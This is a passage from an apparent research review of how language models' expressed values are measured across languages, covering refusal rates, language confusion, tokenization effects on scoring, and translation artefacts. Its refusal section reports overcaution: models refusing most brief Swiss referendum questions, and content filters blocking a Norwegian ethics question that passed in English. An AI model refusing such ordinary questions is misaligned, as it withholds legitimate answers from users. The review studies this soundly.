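Telling the strongest models, Gemma-4-31B, Kimi-K2, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3, to answer as a Sri Lankan changed their accuracy by only −1.3 to +3.3 points compared with the universal prompt. Either these models apply Sri Lankan norms without being told to, or the items have answers that people in most countries would accept.

The published examples support the second explanation. In one, the question is how to respond peacefully to a colleague who spreads false rumours. The correct answer is to talk to him calmly, and the alternative, which few people anywhere would defend, is to spread a false rumour about him. The item is labelled "peace", a value that only 31.6% of the survey respondents endorsed, so it should not have been among the 40. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge that many of the values in their test are widely shared,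 and describe it as a test of applying such values in Sri Lankan settings.

A model with an English-like default could therefore score well. Gemma's 95% in Sinhala is good evidence that it understands the language and recognizes conventional moral answers, but weak evidence that it is closer to Sri Lankans than to Americans, since no one gave the items to Americans. Command-R's accuracy fell from 71% to 29% on the same items and answer key, so most of the fall must come from its poor Sinhala, unless the translation changed many items.

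Measuring agreement would require questions that Sri Lankans and another population answer differently. It would also require a Tamil version, since the current test covers only Sinhala and English.

One small model, the untrained Qwen3.5-4B, did react strongly to the Sri Lankan prompt. Its score in Sinhala fell 41 points, from about 69% under the universal prompt to 29%. If it was right on 75% of its valid answers under both prompts, its share of invalid answers must have risen from about 7% to 62%. The prompt may have disrupted the format of its answers without changing its choices.

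### How often models refuse, by language

Political questions produce the highest refusal rates, which depend heavily on language and wording. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss referendum questions to models in several languages, including Romansh, a Swiss national language with little text. Gemini refused 98% of the questions in German with a brief prompt, but 13% with a prompt that gave the full context. In Romansh it refused 54%. With longer prompts, Grok refused 50% to 73% in French and 22% to 27% in German. Refusals therefore did not simply increase as text became scarcer.

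Mistral refused 42% of the brief Romansh questions, which inflated its share of yes votes in that language. A researcher who looked only at the remaining answers could have mistaken this effect for a difference in political views.

The same ethical question can also get an answer in one language and a refusal in another. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), content filters on GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Phi-4 blocked a Norwegian prompt on whether it is ethical to genetically modify humans, but not the same prompt in English.

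Survey respondents also leave questions unanswered. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) used 47 questions from the European Social Survey, of which respondents answered 45.4 on average. They most often skipped the questions about their position on the left-right political scale (14.9%) and whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment (13.2%). At least one model refused each question completely, and the researchers left both out of their main analysis. This made the models comparable but removed questions that people also found sensitive.

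Outside politics, refusals can be very rare, even in low-resource languages. *HealMed* (2026) asked medical questions in nine languages and collected 400 replies per language from each model. GPT-4o refused 1.5% of the time in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. Across all nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. These rates may not hold for value probes, because questions about abortion or the government are more likely to trigger refusals than medical ones. Safety training also transfers poorly to several African languages, so a low refusal rate in them may only mean that the model fails to recognize sensitive questions.

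Some measured refusal rates are too low because automatic judges miss refusals. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that models often refused indirectly in Farsi, giving an explanation or a legal alternative first and sometimes never stating the refusal. The judge, a language model, recognized refusals only when they came at the start of the reply.

Whether refusals are rarer than invalid answers depends on the questions and the model. Muthugala and colleagues counted every reply without a label as invalid, so their figures include any refusals the program recognized. At most 1.1% of the large models' replies were invalid, so recorded refusals were rare on everyday moral items. The two untrained Qwen models reached 25% to 35% in Sinhala, probably mostly because of format failures. Agarwal and colleagues had the same problem when their models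 followed Hindi instructions too poorly to complete one of the tests. On the Swiss referendum questions, however, large models often refused even though they understood the format.

### Replies in the wrong language

Language confusion occurs when a model replies in a language other than the one requested. The Language Confusion Benchmark, from *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024), tests for it in 15 languages. Some prompts are entirely in the target language, and others are in English with an instruction to answer in the target language (*When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, 2026). The unintended language is often English. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B switched mostly to English.

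*Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) measures the share of all tokens in the right language and the share of sentences in which at least 90% of the tokens are in the right language. If each word is one token, a sentence with one English name passes the second measure if it has nine Hindi words but fails if it has eight, at 89%. Neither measure can distinguish a real switch of language from a name or loanword. *TLPO* (2026) therefore scored replies twice, once ignoring English words and once counting them as errors. Reporting both results would also suit value probes in Hindi or Swahili, since speakers of these languages use English words themselves.

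Recent commercial models mix languages less often, but they still do it. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) looked for stray Latin letters in replies that should have been in other scripts, and found them in 0.35% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4, 0.67% from GPT-5-Chat and 5.07% from Qwen3-235B. This kind of check would not detect English in a Hausa or Swahili reply, because both languages normally use the Latin alphabet. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* cites earlier research that found that mixing is especially common in low-resource languages.

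Language confusion is rarely visible in a forced choice, since the number 7 or the letter A looks the same whatever language the model was using. It matters more in written answers, where a switch to English might also bring in opinions common in English text. The Norwegian study's design could test this, since it combined English and Norwegian prompts with instructions to reply in either language, giving four conditions. The same design in Hausa would show whether a model's opinion depends on the language it reads or the language it writes.

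### Forced choices and open answers

Kabir and colleagues tested how much the form of the answer affects the result. They asked five models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, ten questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's 24 questions. The models had to answer as a person from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States, in English and in the country's language. Each question came in four forms: with the usual options, with the options reversed, as an open question with a demand to take a clear stance, and as an open question with an invitation to speak freely. GPT-4o then matched the open replies to the survey options.

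They conclude that models match survey answers better when allowed to answer freely. The usual forced choice produced the best exact match with the survey in only 33.3% of cases in English and about 20% in the local languages. But there were only 15 combinations of model and country, so these percentages represent five and three cases. If all four forms were equally good, each would come out best in about four cases by chance.

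Letting models answer freely instead of forcing a choice raised some scores and lowered others. Llama 3.3, replying in German in the role of a German, rose from 51.1% with a forced choice to 86.7% with a free answer, on a score that gives partial credit for near misses. GPT-4o, replying in English in the role of a Bangladeshi, fell from 85.0% to 61.6% on the same score. The form of the question clearly affects the results, but they do not establish that open questions are more accurate.

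Forced choices hide reluctance to answer. With fixed options, every reply fitted one of them. With open questions, between 4.75% and 7% of the replies for Germany and the United States fitted none of the options, mostly on abortion and the importance of God, but no replies for Bangladesh did this. Older models could be far more reluctant. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Llama 3 8B refused 54.6% of requests to judge whether a text was offensive when the prompt did not force an answer.

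Some replies that fitted no option still contained a view, such as that abortion should be left to the woman, in consultation with her doctor and loved ones. Kabir and colleagues interpret such replies as reflecting German and American values, but a different coder might have placed this one near the "justifiable" end of the scale. With open questions, a judge must interpret the model's reply because the model doesn't choose an option. Two of the researchers checked 200 of GPT-4o's interpretations and agreed with 95.7% overall, but the rate for Bengali could be lower.

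Open questions worked worst in Bengali, which Kabir and colleagues call resource-scarce. They correlated each model's scores on Hofstede's six dimensions with those of Bangladesh. With open questions, nine of the ten correlations were positive in English, but nine of the ten were negative in Bengali. Both languages were compared with the same country, so language is the likelier cause of the difference. The researchers also noticed that the Bengali replies contained little detail or reasoning. However, a correlation across six dimensions has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, and none of the Bengali ones did. The World Values Survey results cannot resolve this, because three of the four Bengali columns in the February 2025 preprint repeat the English scores, shifted by one column.

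## How tokenization affects the answers that are measured

Even a valid reply in the right language can get a misleading score because of how the model splits text into tokens. Languages with little training text usually need more tokens per word than English, which may make a question harder for the model to understand. The extra tokens can also distort results that researchers calculate from token probabilities rather than written answers.

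### How a tokenizer splits text

A tokenizer is a program that converts text into tokens. Developers usually build it before they train the model, by counting which sequences are frequent in a large sample of text. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, every byte starts as its own token. Each round then merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. If "t" and "h" form that pair, "th" becomes a token, and a later round may merge it with "e" to make "the". The rounds continue until the vocabulary reaches its planned size, which is about 200,000 tokens for GPT-5.

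Common English words become single tokens this way, while words that are rare in the sample stay split into several tokens. The script also matters, because computers store an English letter as one byte but an Amharic character as three. It therefore takes two merges to build a single Amharic character and more to build a word.

Fertility measures the result:

fertility = number of tokens / number of words

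Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, calculated it for 11 tokenizers on translations of the same sentences. GPT-5's tokenizer gave these values:

| Language | Tokens per word |
|---|---|
| English | 1.22 |
| Hausa | 1.64 |
| Igbo | 1.73 |
| Swahili | 1.87 |
| Yoruba | 2.26 |
| Shona | 2.62 |
| Zulu | 2.75 |
| Amharic | 8.97 |

Amharic's fertility is 11.90 with Llama 3.1's tokenizer, 3.74 with Llama 4's and 3.04 with Gemma 4's. Llama 4 and GPT-5 have vocabularies of similar size, so fertility depends on how much of the vocabulary goes to Amharic script.

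Fertility is also a poor guide to how much text a language has. Hausa has a lower fertility than Swahili, although its share of websites is a fifteenth as large. Both languages use the Latin alphabet, but Swahili expresses more grammar within each word.

Differences in word length also complicate comparisons with English. Somide divides a language's fertility by that of English and treats the ratio, 2.26 for Zulu, as the extra tokens needed to express the same meaning. This interpretation is correct only if both texts have the same number of words. If a sentence has 20 words in English and 14 in Zulu, it takes about 24 tokens in English and 39 in Zulu, a ratio of 1.6.

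*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports the developers' own measurements of fertility before and after they adapted a tokenizer to Indian languages. Fertility fell from 2.05 to 1.66 in Hindi, from 3.06 to 2.14 in Bengali, from 3.77 to 2.29 in Tamil and from 4.97 to 2.77 in Malayalam. These figures are not directly comparable with Somide's because the text samples differ.

Adding more text in a language to a tokenizer's training sample does not always lower that language's fertility. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) raised the share of Nepali in the sample, but fertility barely changed because of the pre-tokenizer, a set of rules that splits text into chunks before the tokenizer learns its merges. If those rules do not treat Nepali vowel signs as letters, they split words at the vowel signs, and no later merge can rejoin the pieces.

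Tokenizers have improved considerably for some languages. Kazemi and colleagues report that the tokenizer OpenAI released with GPT-4o in 2024 cut the company's example Hindi text from 90 tokens to 31. They largely credit the new tokenizer for GPT-4o's better handling of languages other than English. But OpenAI also changed the model, so the lower error rates Kazemi and colleagues found for values in low-resource languages cannot be attributed to either change specifically.

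### Fertility and understanding

The number of tokens alone is unlikely to matter much for a value probe. A 50-word question in Amharic takes about 450 tokens on GPT-5's tokenizer, a tiny fraction of what current models can process at once. A more plausible problem is that the individual tokens carry little meaning. A model can learn what "duty" means from every sentence that contains that token. If a Hausa word splits into three fragments that also occur in unrelated words, the model has to infer the meaning from their combination, with fewer examples to learn from.

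Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, tested whether fertility, the number of tokens per word, predicts accuracy. They gave models multiple-choice questions on five subjects, such as geography and microeconomics, in 16 African languages. For each of ten models and each subject, they fitted a straight line relating accuracy to fertility. All 50 lines slope downwards; 24 of the slopes are statistically significant, and 12 remain so after correction for the number of tests. In those 12, each additional token per word is associated with a fall in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

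The 50 results are less independent than they look, because they all use the same languages. The published test statistics imply 17 data points per line, not 16. If the 17th point is English, it strengthens the slopes, because English has low fertility and high accuracy.

The study also does not separate the effect of tokenization from that of scarce training text, as Lundin and colleagues acknowledge. A language with little text gets fewer merges in the tokenizer, and the model is trained on fewer examples of it. Accuracy would therefore fall as fertility (the average number of tokens per word) rises, even if splitting words did no harm.

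Somide found no such relationship for GPT-4o. Across 15 African languages, the correlation between relative fertility and average accuracy on three tests was 0.04, or 0.21 without Amharic. With so few languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, Swahili and Wolof, for example, have almost the same fertility (1.87 and 1.85), but GPT-4o's accuracy was 74.4% in Swahili and 37.0% in Wolof. Somide attributes such gaps to the amount of training text, which he did not measure.

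The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lundin and colleagues found that only one of GPT-4o's five slopes was significant, and none was after correction. However, the two studies seem to have measured Amharic's fertility differently. Lundin and colleagues place it in the middle of their range, whereas Somide's value of 11.9 is far above that of any language in Latin script. Lundin and colleagues' line for Llama 3.1 405B in microeconomics would predict an accuracy of −125% at that value.

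Separating the effect of tokenization from that of scarce training text requires models that differ only in their tokenizer. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained such models with 54 tokenizers and tested them in 31 languages. They measured how well each model predicted text in bits per byte, where lower is better. The choice of tokenizer made the most difference in languages with the least training text. Within a language, higher fertility also went with worse prediction, but the relationship weakened once they accounted for how much text each model had seen.

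This is better evidence that tokenization itself matters, but giving a low-resource language more tokens of its own may not help. When Meister and colleagues gave Tamil the largest share of the text used to build the tokenizer, prediction in Tamil worsened by 0.267 bits per byte, more than in any other language. It still worsened by 0.14 bits per byte when the models saw no training text twice. Meister and colleagues suspect the models had too little Tamil text to learn the additional tokens. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) also reviews controlled experiments in which lower fertility did not reliably improve results.

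In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) looked for the direction in Qwen3-32B's internal activity that separates its usual assistant behaviour from role-playing. This direction was less similar to the English one in languages with less web text, with a similarity of 0.91 for Spanish and 0.38 for Swahili, where 1 means identical. The pattern remained after they controlled for fertility, so tokenization does not fully explain it.

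None of these studies measured answers to questions about values, so the claim that tokenization changes the values a model expresses is an inference from its effects on text prediction and, less certainly, on accuracy. Researchers could test this directly without a new model. A tokenizer normally splits a word in only one way, but the model can also process other splits, so they could give an open model the same Hausa question in several splits and compare its answers. The wording and training text would stay the same, but the test might overstate the effect because unusual splits would be unfamiliar to the model.

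### Scoring answers by token probability

In studies that measure the probabilities a model assigns to the permitted answers, tokenization can also distort the score of a model that understands the question perfectly. This does not apply to studies in which the model writes a number, such as that of Kazemi and colleagues.

The cloze (fill-in-the-gap) probes of Arora and colleagues compare two opposite words in a gap, which works directly only if each word is a single token. In Tagalog, one of the languages they tested, "important" is "mahalaga" but "unimportant" is normally two words, "hindi mahalaga". A researcher can use one gap per token, but scoring each gap separately treats the tokens as independent. Replacing the phrase with a one-token word may change the meaning, and dropping such questions removes more of them in languages whose words the tokenizer splits heavily.

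With models that write text from left to right, researchers can take a shortcut and read only the probability of each option's first token. This fails when two options start with the same token. In Amharic, "I agree" is እስማማለሁ and "I disagree" is አልስማማም. The first characters differ, but their first two bytes are identical. If the tokenizer splits these characters into single bytes, both answers begin with the same token, and its probability doesn't show which answer the model prefers. A fertility near 12, as with Llama 3.1's tokenizer, suggests that such splits are common.

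Reading a model's answer from its first token can also fail in English. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes replies that open with other words, such as "I believe the answer is A", and replies such as "A possible answer could be C", where the first token looks like option A. The effect can be large in small models. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma 7B scored 30.2% on a general knowledge test by first token and 50.8% by its written answers, although Mistral 7B's scores were nearly equal (53.2% and 53.6%). *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first tokens match written answers very poorly. Many value probes cover sensitive topics, on which the paper warns that first tokens are especially unreliable because refusals are likely.

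### Total and per-token probability

Scoring the whole answer avoids the problem of shared first tokens, but the researcher then has to choose how to combine the probabilities. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the usual choices are

total = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

per-token score = total^(1/n)

Suppose option A has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and option B has six with a probability of 0.75 each. A has the higher total probability (0.5² = 0.25, against 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18), but B has the higher per-token score (0.75, against 0.5). If these are the only options and the researcher rescales the scores to add up to 100%, A's share is 58% by total probability and 40% by per-token score. In a study that compares whole distributions, the same model would seem to lean towards A or B depending on the scoring rule.

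The per-token score depends on the tokenizer even when the model's belief does not. In the table below, option B always has the same total probability, but the tokenizer splits it into fewer pieces:

| Tokens in option B | Probability of each token | Total for B | Per-token score for B | Per-token winner (A scores 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.75 | B |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.56 | B |
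| 2 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.42 | A |

Splitting a word into many tokens tends to raise its per-token score because the last pieces are easy to predict from the first ones. This favours whichever answer option the tokenizer splits most, which may differ between Hausa and English.

Splitting words into more tokens does not raise the total in this way, but longer wording usually lowers it, because each additional word could have been a different one. In Hausa, "I agree" takes two words ("na yarda") and "I disagree" takes three ("ban yarda ba"). A lower total for disagreement could therefore result from the longer phrase rather than the model's opinion.

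### Remedies and their faults

Numbering the options makes the answers short and nearly equal in length in any language. But it does not remove order effects, so researchers still have to vary the order of the options. Scales from 1 to 10 add another problem. Some tokenizers split numbers into single digits, so the answers 1 and 10 start with the same token even though they are at opposite ends of the scale.

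In 2018, Nigerian respondents' mean answer on the importance of God was 9.46. If a model matched their answers exactly, but the researcher counted every initial "1" as the answer 1, even when it began a "10", the model's mean would appear to be about 1.7. Labelling the options from A to J would prevent this error, but it would put Latin letters into a prompt that may otherwise be entirely in Amharic or Hindi script.

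Output prefilling supplies the opening of the reply, such as "The answer is", so that the label should come next. It reduces the problem of replies that begin with other words, but it can also hide a refusal that the model would otherwise have written. In a multilingual study, researchers must also translate the opening.

Scoring the model's written replies is closest to what a user would see, and it works for commercial models that do not expose probabilities. It requires repeated runs to estimate a distribution, a reliable way to interpret replies in each language, and a rule for invalid answers. Token limits can add to the invalid answers. With GPT-5's tokenizer, a 50-token limit allows about 41 English words but only five or six Amharic ones, so an Amharic reply may break off before it reaches the answer.

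Researchers can also report the total, the per-token score and the written answer side by side. If all three place a model closer to Hausa speakers than to Americans, the scoring rule probably doesn't explain the result. The result could still be wrong, because an error in how the model interprets the question can produce the same wrong answer under every rule. If the rules give different results, a researcher could pick the most favourable one, so it is safer to name the main rule before running the test.

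## How translation changes the question

Translating a question into Hausa can change its meaning, so a model that interprets the Hausa correctly may still answer a different question from the English one. Researchers who compare answers across languages may then mistake an effect of translation for a difference in values.

### What native speakers found in the questionnaires

Several of the native speakers who checked the World Values Survey's questionnaires for Kazemi and colleagues noticed changes in meaning from the English version. The Hausa version translates "crime" as "ta'addanci", which is closer to "terrorism", so a question about how often crime occurs would ask about something rarer and more serious. The Swahili word used for "religion", "imani", usually means faith or belief, which people can value without caring much about organized religion. Some of the Shona questions use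 unfamiliar wording that is understandable but not quite right.

The clearest change is in a Vietnamese item. The English statement is "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer", but the Vietnamese one is about a mother who spends too much time working. Someone who approves of working mothers could easily agree with the Vietnamese statement, because "too much" already implies a problem.

Not every note points to an error. The Vietnamese reviewer also objected that the translation implies men are better at business than women, but the English questionnaire asks whether men make better business executives. Kazemi and colleagues caution that reviewers differ in what they consider a significant discrepancy, so a language with fewer notes does not necessarily have a better questionnaire.

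Languages with plenty of text have the same problem. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites a survey item on whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. The German version refers to sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version refers to sex outside a formal (marital) relationship. An unmarried couple who have lived together for ten years fall under the Arabic wording but not the German one. If Egyptians rate casual sex as less justifiable than Germans do, the wording may explain part of the difference.

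### Where the translated wording comes from

Researchers can take the wording from the survey's own questionnaire, as both Kazemi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did. The model then reads the same wording that respondents heard, including any flaws. These flaws can last for decades, because the World Values Survey reuses the previous wave's translation whenever it repeats an item, to keep answers comparable over time. Models have also probably seen the survey's questions and published results in training, as *People Are Not Just Their Countries* points out. A model that recognizes an official item could repeat the published result.

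Official questionnaires also don't supply the rest of the prompt, such as the country framing or the instruction to reply with a number. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn observe that most earlier studies relied on existing translations without explaining how they turned the questions into prompts, or used machine translation with only automatic checks.

Machine translation lets researchers cover many languages, including the 107 that Jin and colleagues tested. But its quality varies by language and is likely to be worst for languages with little training text. If a model's answers in Hausa differ more from its English answers than its German answers do, the cause may be the model's handling of Hausa or the quality of the translation.

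Durmus and colleagues had the tested model translate the questions. Kazemi and colleagues object that the translated questions can differ from those that respondents answered, which would exaggerate the model's errors. Self-translation could also hide errors. If a model translates "crime" with the wrong Hausa word and then interprets that word as "crime", its answer will match its English one even though a Hausa speaker would read a different question. Using a separate model to translate avoids this problem. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, translated their prompts into Danish, Dutch and Portuguese with GPT-3.5-turbo and checked the results by hand, but they also tested GPT-3.5-turbo.

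Native speakers can also correct a machine translation. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn kept the official World Values Survey wording but used this method for the prompt text and for Hofstede's questions in Dutch and Hindi, which had no official translation. Native-speaking volunteers checked that each component was understandable and culturally appropriate. The researchers translated recurring parts, such as answer scales, only once per language to keep them identical across questions. Only one of the earlier multilingual studies they reviewed had native speakers correct the machine translations, and it covered just English and Arabic. Corrected translations are probably the most faithful to the English, but the survey's respondents may have heard different wording.

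### Why correcting an official item can make the comparison worse

Suppose 72% of Vietnamese respondents agreed with the official wording of the statement about mothers who work too much, but only 45% would have agreed with an accurate translation. A model that represents these people perfectly would give 72% for the official wording and 45% for the accurate translation. A researcher who corrected the translation would compare the model's 45% with the recorded 72% and wrongly report a 27-point error. Kazemi and colleagues therefore left the official wording unchanged and recorded the discrepancies in their dataset.

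Researchers need the official item to compare a model with respondents. But to compare the model's Vietnamese answers with its English ones, they need two questions with the same meaning, which the official Vietnamese and English versions do not have.

Keeping the official wording does not fully solve the problem either, because respondents and models may handle a flawed translation differently. A person who hears an odd phrase in a face-to-face interview can guess the intended meaning or ask the interviewer. A model may take the phrase literally, or it may recognize the well-known English question it was translated from.

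### Back-translation and its blind spots

In a back-translation, a second translator or program puts the translated question back into the original language, and the researcher checks whether the meaning has changed. Muthugala and colleagues did this for 500 of the Sinhala training examples they had produced with Google Translate. The mean similarity to the English was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match, and they report needing only minor edits. This figure does not cover their test of Sri Lankan values, which they wrote in Sinhala, translated into English with Gemini 3 Pro and had annotators verify.

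A mean score can hide many bad translations. If 400 of 500 items score 0.95 and the other 100 score 0.50, the mean is still 0.86. For a value probe, the lowest scores and the questions they belong to are more useful than the mean.

How similarity is measured also matters. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compares English scenarios with their back-translations by word overlap and by a program's estimate of how similar their meanings are. For Zulu, word overlap was noticeably lower than for the other languages, but the estimated similarity in meaning stayed fairly high. The back-translations may have used synonyms, or their meaning may have changed in ways the program missed. Such programs often give high scores to sentences on the same topic, so a change between "crime" and "terrorism", or between "works" and "works too much", may not lower the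 score.

Back-translation can also hide an error. If a program translates "crime" as "ta'addanci" and then "ta'addanci" as "crime", the English matches the original, but Hausa speakers read a question about terrorism. An error in the back-translation can also make a good translation look bad. *RealityTest* (2026), a multilingual study of how people question chatbots about their identity, used a model to produce the back-translations in a separate request without access to the original. This prevents the model from copying the English, but not from repeating the same mistaken word pair in both directions.

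Speakers of the language can catch what these comparisons miss. In *RealityTest*, participants rated how clear the scenarios were and how natural the language was, and the researchers compared each language's ratings with those for English. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) describes a check better suited to a value probe. Three reviewers per language scored 100 translated questions from 1 to 5, considering whether the full meaning had survived, including the labels on the answer scale, and whether people would respond to the translation as they would to the English. The second criterion would catch the Vietnamese "too much". Agreement between the reviewers was moderate to substantial (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 to 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so a single reviewer is not enough.

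### Two independent translations of the same questions

If a result depends on one translator's choices, a second translation should change it. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) tested this in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They used the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They gave it to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times each, then replaced the official Spanish and French versions with machine translations by DeepL. The new Spanish translation worded 55 of the 62 statements differently.

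The researchers calculated 30 shifts between languages, one for each combination of model, axis and language pair. With the official versions, 13 shifts were robust, meaning that they kept their direction when the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions. Twelve of these were also robust in the same direction with the new translations. Six other shifts were robust only with the new translations.

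In a separate test, Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded all three official versions, including the English one, by translating them into German and back. These are some of the shifts, in points on the questionnaire's scale, where a positive number means further right or more authoritarian than in English:

| Model and comparison with English | Official versions | New translations | Reworded versions |
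|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, French, economic | 4.78 | 5.63 | 2.59 |
| GPT-3.5, Spanish, economic | 2.13 | 2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o, French, social | −2.41 | −2.00 | −2.42 |
| GPT-5.2, French, economic | −1.72 | −1.63 | −3.06 |
| Qwen-2.5, Spanish, economic | 0.00 | 0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large, Spanish, economic | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

Rewording the statements changed the results more than retranslating them did, probably because rewording also changed the English baseline. In four of the models, the economic score was 0.9 to 2.5 points further right with the reworded English statements, a difference as large as many of those between languages. The researchers ran the versions in separate sessions, so the wording may not account for all of this difference. Still, if rewording the English can shift the score by one or two points, a shift of that size between English and another language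 is weak evidence of a difference in values.

Spanish and French are among the easiest languages for translation programs. Two independent translations into Hausa or Amharic would probably differ more, so a result that held in both would be more convincing. The two translations could still share an error, for example if neither program translated a concept well.

### Putting the translated wording back into English

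Researchers can also measure how much of a shift comes from the wording. They translate the foreign item back into English as literally as possible, give that version to the model in English, and compare the answer with the model's answers to the original English item and to the foreign one. The native speaker's note on the Vietnamese item already supplies the back-translation. The answers below are invented, and none of the prompts names a country:

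| What the model reads | Replies that agree |
|---|---|
| Original English: a mother "works for pay" | 30% |
| Back-translation in English: she "spends too much time working" | 65% |
| Official Vietnamese item | 70% |

The total shift splits into two parts:

total shift = (back-translation − original) + (Vietnamese − back-translation)

40 points = 35 points + 5 points

The first part comes from the change of wording, and the second from the change of language and anything else that the back-translation missed. The middle row shows that the model gives almost the same answer to the same question in English as in Vietnamese. Without that row, the model would seem to adopt Vietnamese opinion when it reads Vietnamese, since its 70% is close to the respondents' 72% in the earlier example.

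This changes how to test for an English-like default. Researchers should compare the Vietnamese answer with the 65%, not the 30%. A model that answers the same way in Vietnamese as in English would answer about 65%, and a researcher who had only the original English item would conclude that it had no such default. If the model instead answered 30% in Vietnamese, it would appear to default to English, but 30% would not be its English answer to the translated question. The model might have matched the translation to the original item, or failed to account for the words "too much".

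The remaining 5 points may be noise. To find out, the researcher can reword the original English item several times without changing its meaning. If those versions give results between 26% and 36%, this 10-point spread could explain the 5-point gap but not the 35-point wording effect. Several back-translations by different people would also help, because a single one may exaggerate or soften the key phrase. The calculation assumes that a change of wording has the same effect in both languages, which may not hold if "too much" is stronger in English than the Vietnamese phrase.

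### How translation quality affects answers in Hindi and Swahili

Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, used a similar baseline in a study of stereotypes. The study gave ten open models, with 7 to 11 billion parameters each, a short context and two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The score compares the average probability per token of the two continuations, and 0.5 means no preference. Kumar used Google Translate to translate 362 English items into seven languages, including Hindi and Swahili. For the baseline, which measures the effect of wording alone, Kumar translated the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back.

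The average score was 0.536 in English, 0.506 in Hindi and 0.505 in Swahili. Rewording the English items typically moved a model's average by 0.008, so wording alone does not explain the drops in Hindi and Swahili. The drop in Spanish was 0.007, no larger than the typical effect of rewording.

Some items could not be translated without losing the contrast they tested. In one, a nurse finishes a night shift, and the continuations differ only in whether "she" or "he" was exhausted. Swahili pronouns do not mark gender, so both continuations become the same sentence. Kumar removed 37 translations in which this contrast had disappeared, 14 of them in Swahili. Translation distorted the meaning of other items. The name Ebony was translated as the wood, and "African American" became "African".

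Claude Opus 5.5 then judged whether the remaining 2,497 translations preserved the contrast between the continuations, and rated 69% as fully faithful. Korean had the lowest share, 55%, mostly because the two continuations used different levels of politeness. Translations into a language with plenty of text can therefore be less faithful than translations into one with little, if the grammar of the first requires choices that English leaves open.

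Scores fell by 0.033 on imperfect translations and by 0.018 on faithful ones, so translation errors explain only part of the drop. In Hindi, the drop beyond the effect of rewording was about as large on faithful translations alone (0.028) as on all translations. In Swahili, it was smaller on faithful translations, because imperfect ones had caused part of it. A model rather than a native speaker judged the translations, so it may have missed subtle changes, particularly in Swahili.

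Kumar's results for individual items suggest that the models do not simply respond to Hindi items as they do to the English versions. A model's score on an English item correlated at 0.48 with its score on a reworded English version, but at only 0.23 with its score on the Hindi translation, or 0.27 for faithful translations. Unstable answers in Hindi do not explain this, since scores on original and reworded Hindi items correlated at 0.84. However, those rewordings kept the contrasting words, while translation replaced them. The models may have different associations in Hindi, or the translated words may carry different ones. The items also test stereotypes and are scored by token probability, so the results could differ for survey questions.

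Kumar compared good and bad translations of different items. *MultiLoKo* (2025) compares human and machine translations of the same items, which test factual knowledge rather than values in 31 languages. On average, every model scored lower with machine translation, which sometimes made questions unanswerable. The ranking of models changed little, but *MultiLoKo* urges caution in using machine-translated questions to decide which languages most need improvement. Value studies that use such questions to find the languages in which models do worst face the same risk.

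Some researchers consider translation errors too small to matter. Their evidence is convincing for languages that machines translate well, but it doesn't show that the same holds for Hausa, Amharic or Sinhala. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), a study of moral judgments in English and Chinese, estimates the bias from translation at less than 0.025 standard deviations and the effects of language at more than 1.6. Farid and colleagues tested models on moral questions written in Chinese and machine-translated into five languages. The models did best in Russian (an F1 of 0.51), slightly better than in the original Chinese, so translation into Russian did no visible damage.

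### Whether a question measures the same thing in every country

Even a perfect translation can measure different things in different countries. Two people may agree that democracy is important, one thinking of free elections and the other of order and prosperity. Survey researchers call the requirement that a question work in the same way everywhere measurement invariance. In the usual model, a person's answer x depends on an underlying value v:

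x = a + b × v + error

A country's average answer to a survey question can be modeled as a + bv, where v is the underlying value. Configural invariance means that the same questions reflect the same underlying value in each country. Metric invariance adds that b is equal, so a change in the value moves the answers by the same amount everywhere. Scalar invariance adds that a is equal too, and comparing national averages requires all three. Suppose v is 6 and b is 1 in two countries. If a is 0 in one and 1.5 in the other, perhaps because people there avoid low ratings, the average answers will be 6 and 7.5 even though the two populations have the same values.

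*People Are Not Just Their Countries* cites a warning by Alemán and Woods (2016) that the World Values Survey's value orientations, which are scores that combine several questions, lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. A combined score may still be useful for describing countries if it predicts their other features, such as their institutions, as theory says it should, but this does not show that each question means the same to a Hausa speaker as to a German.

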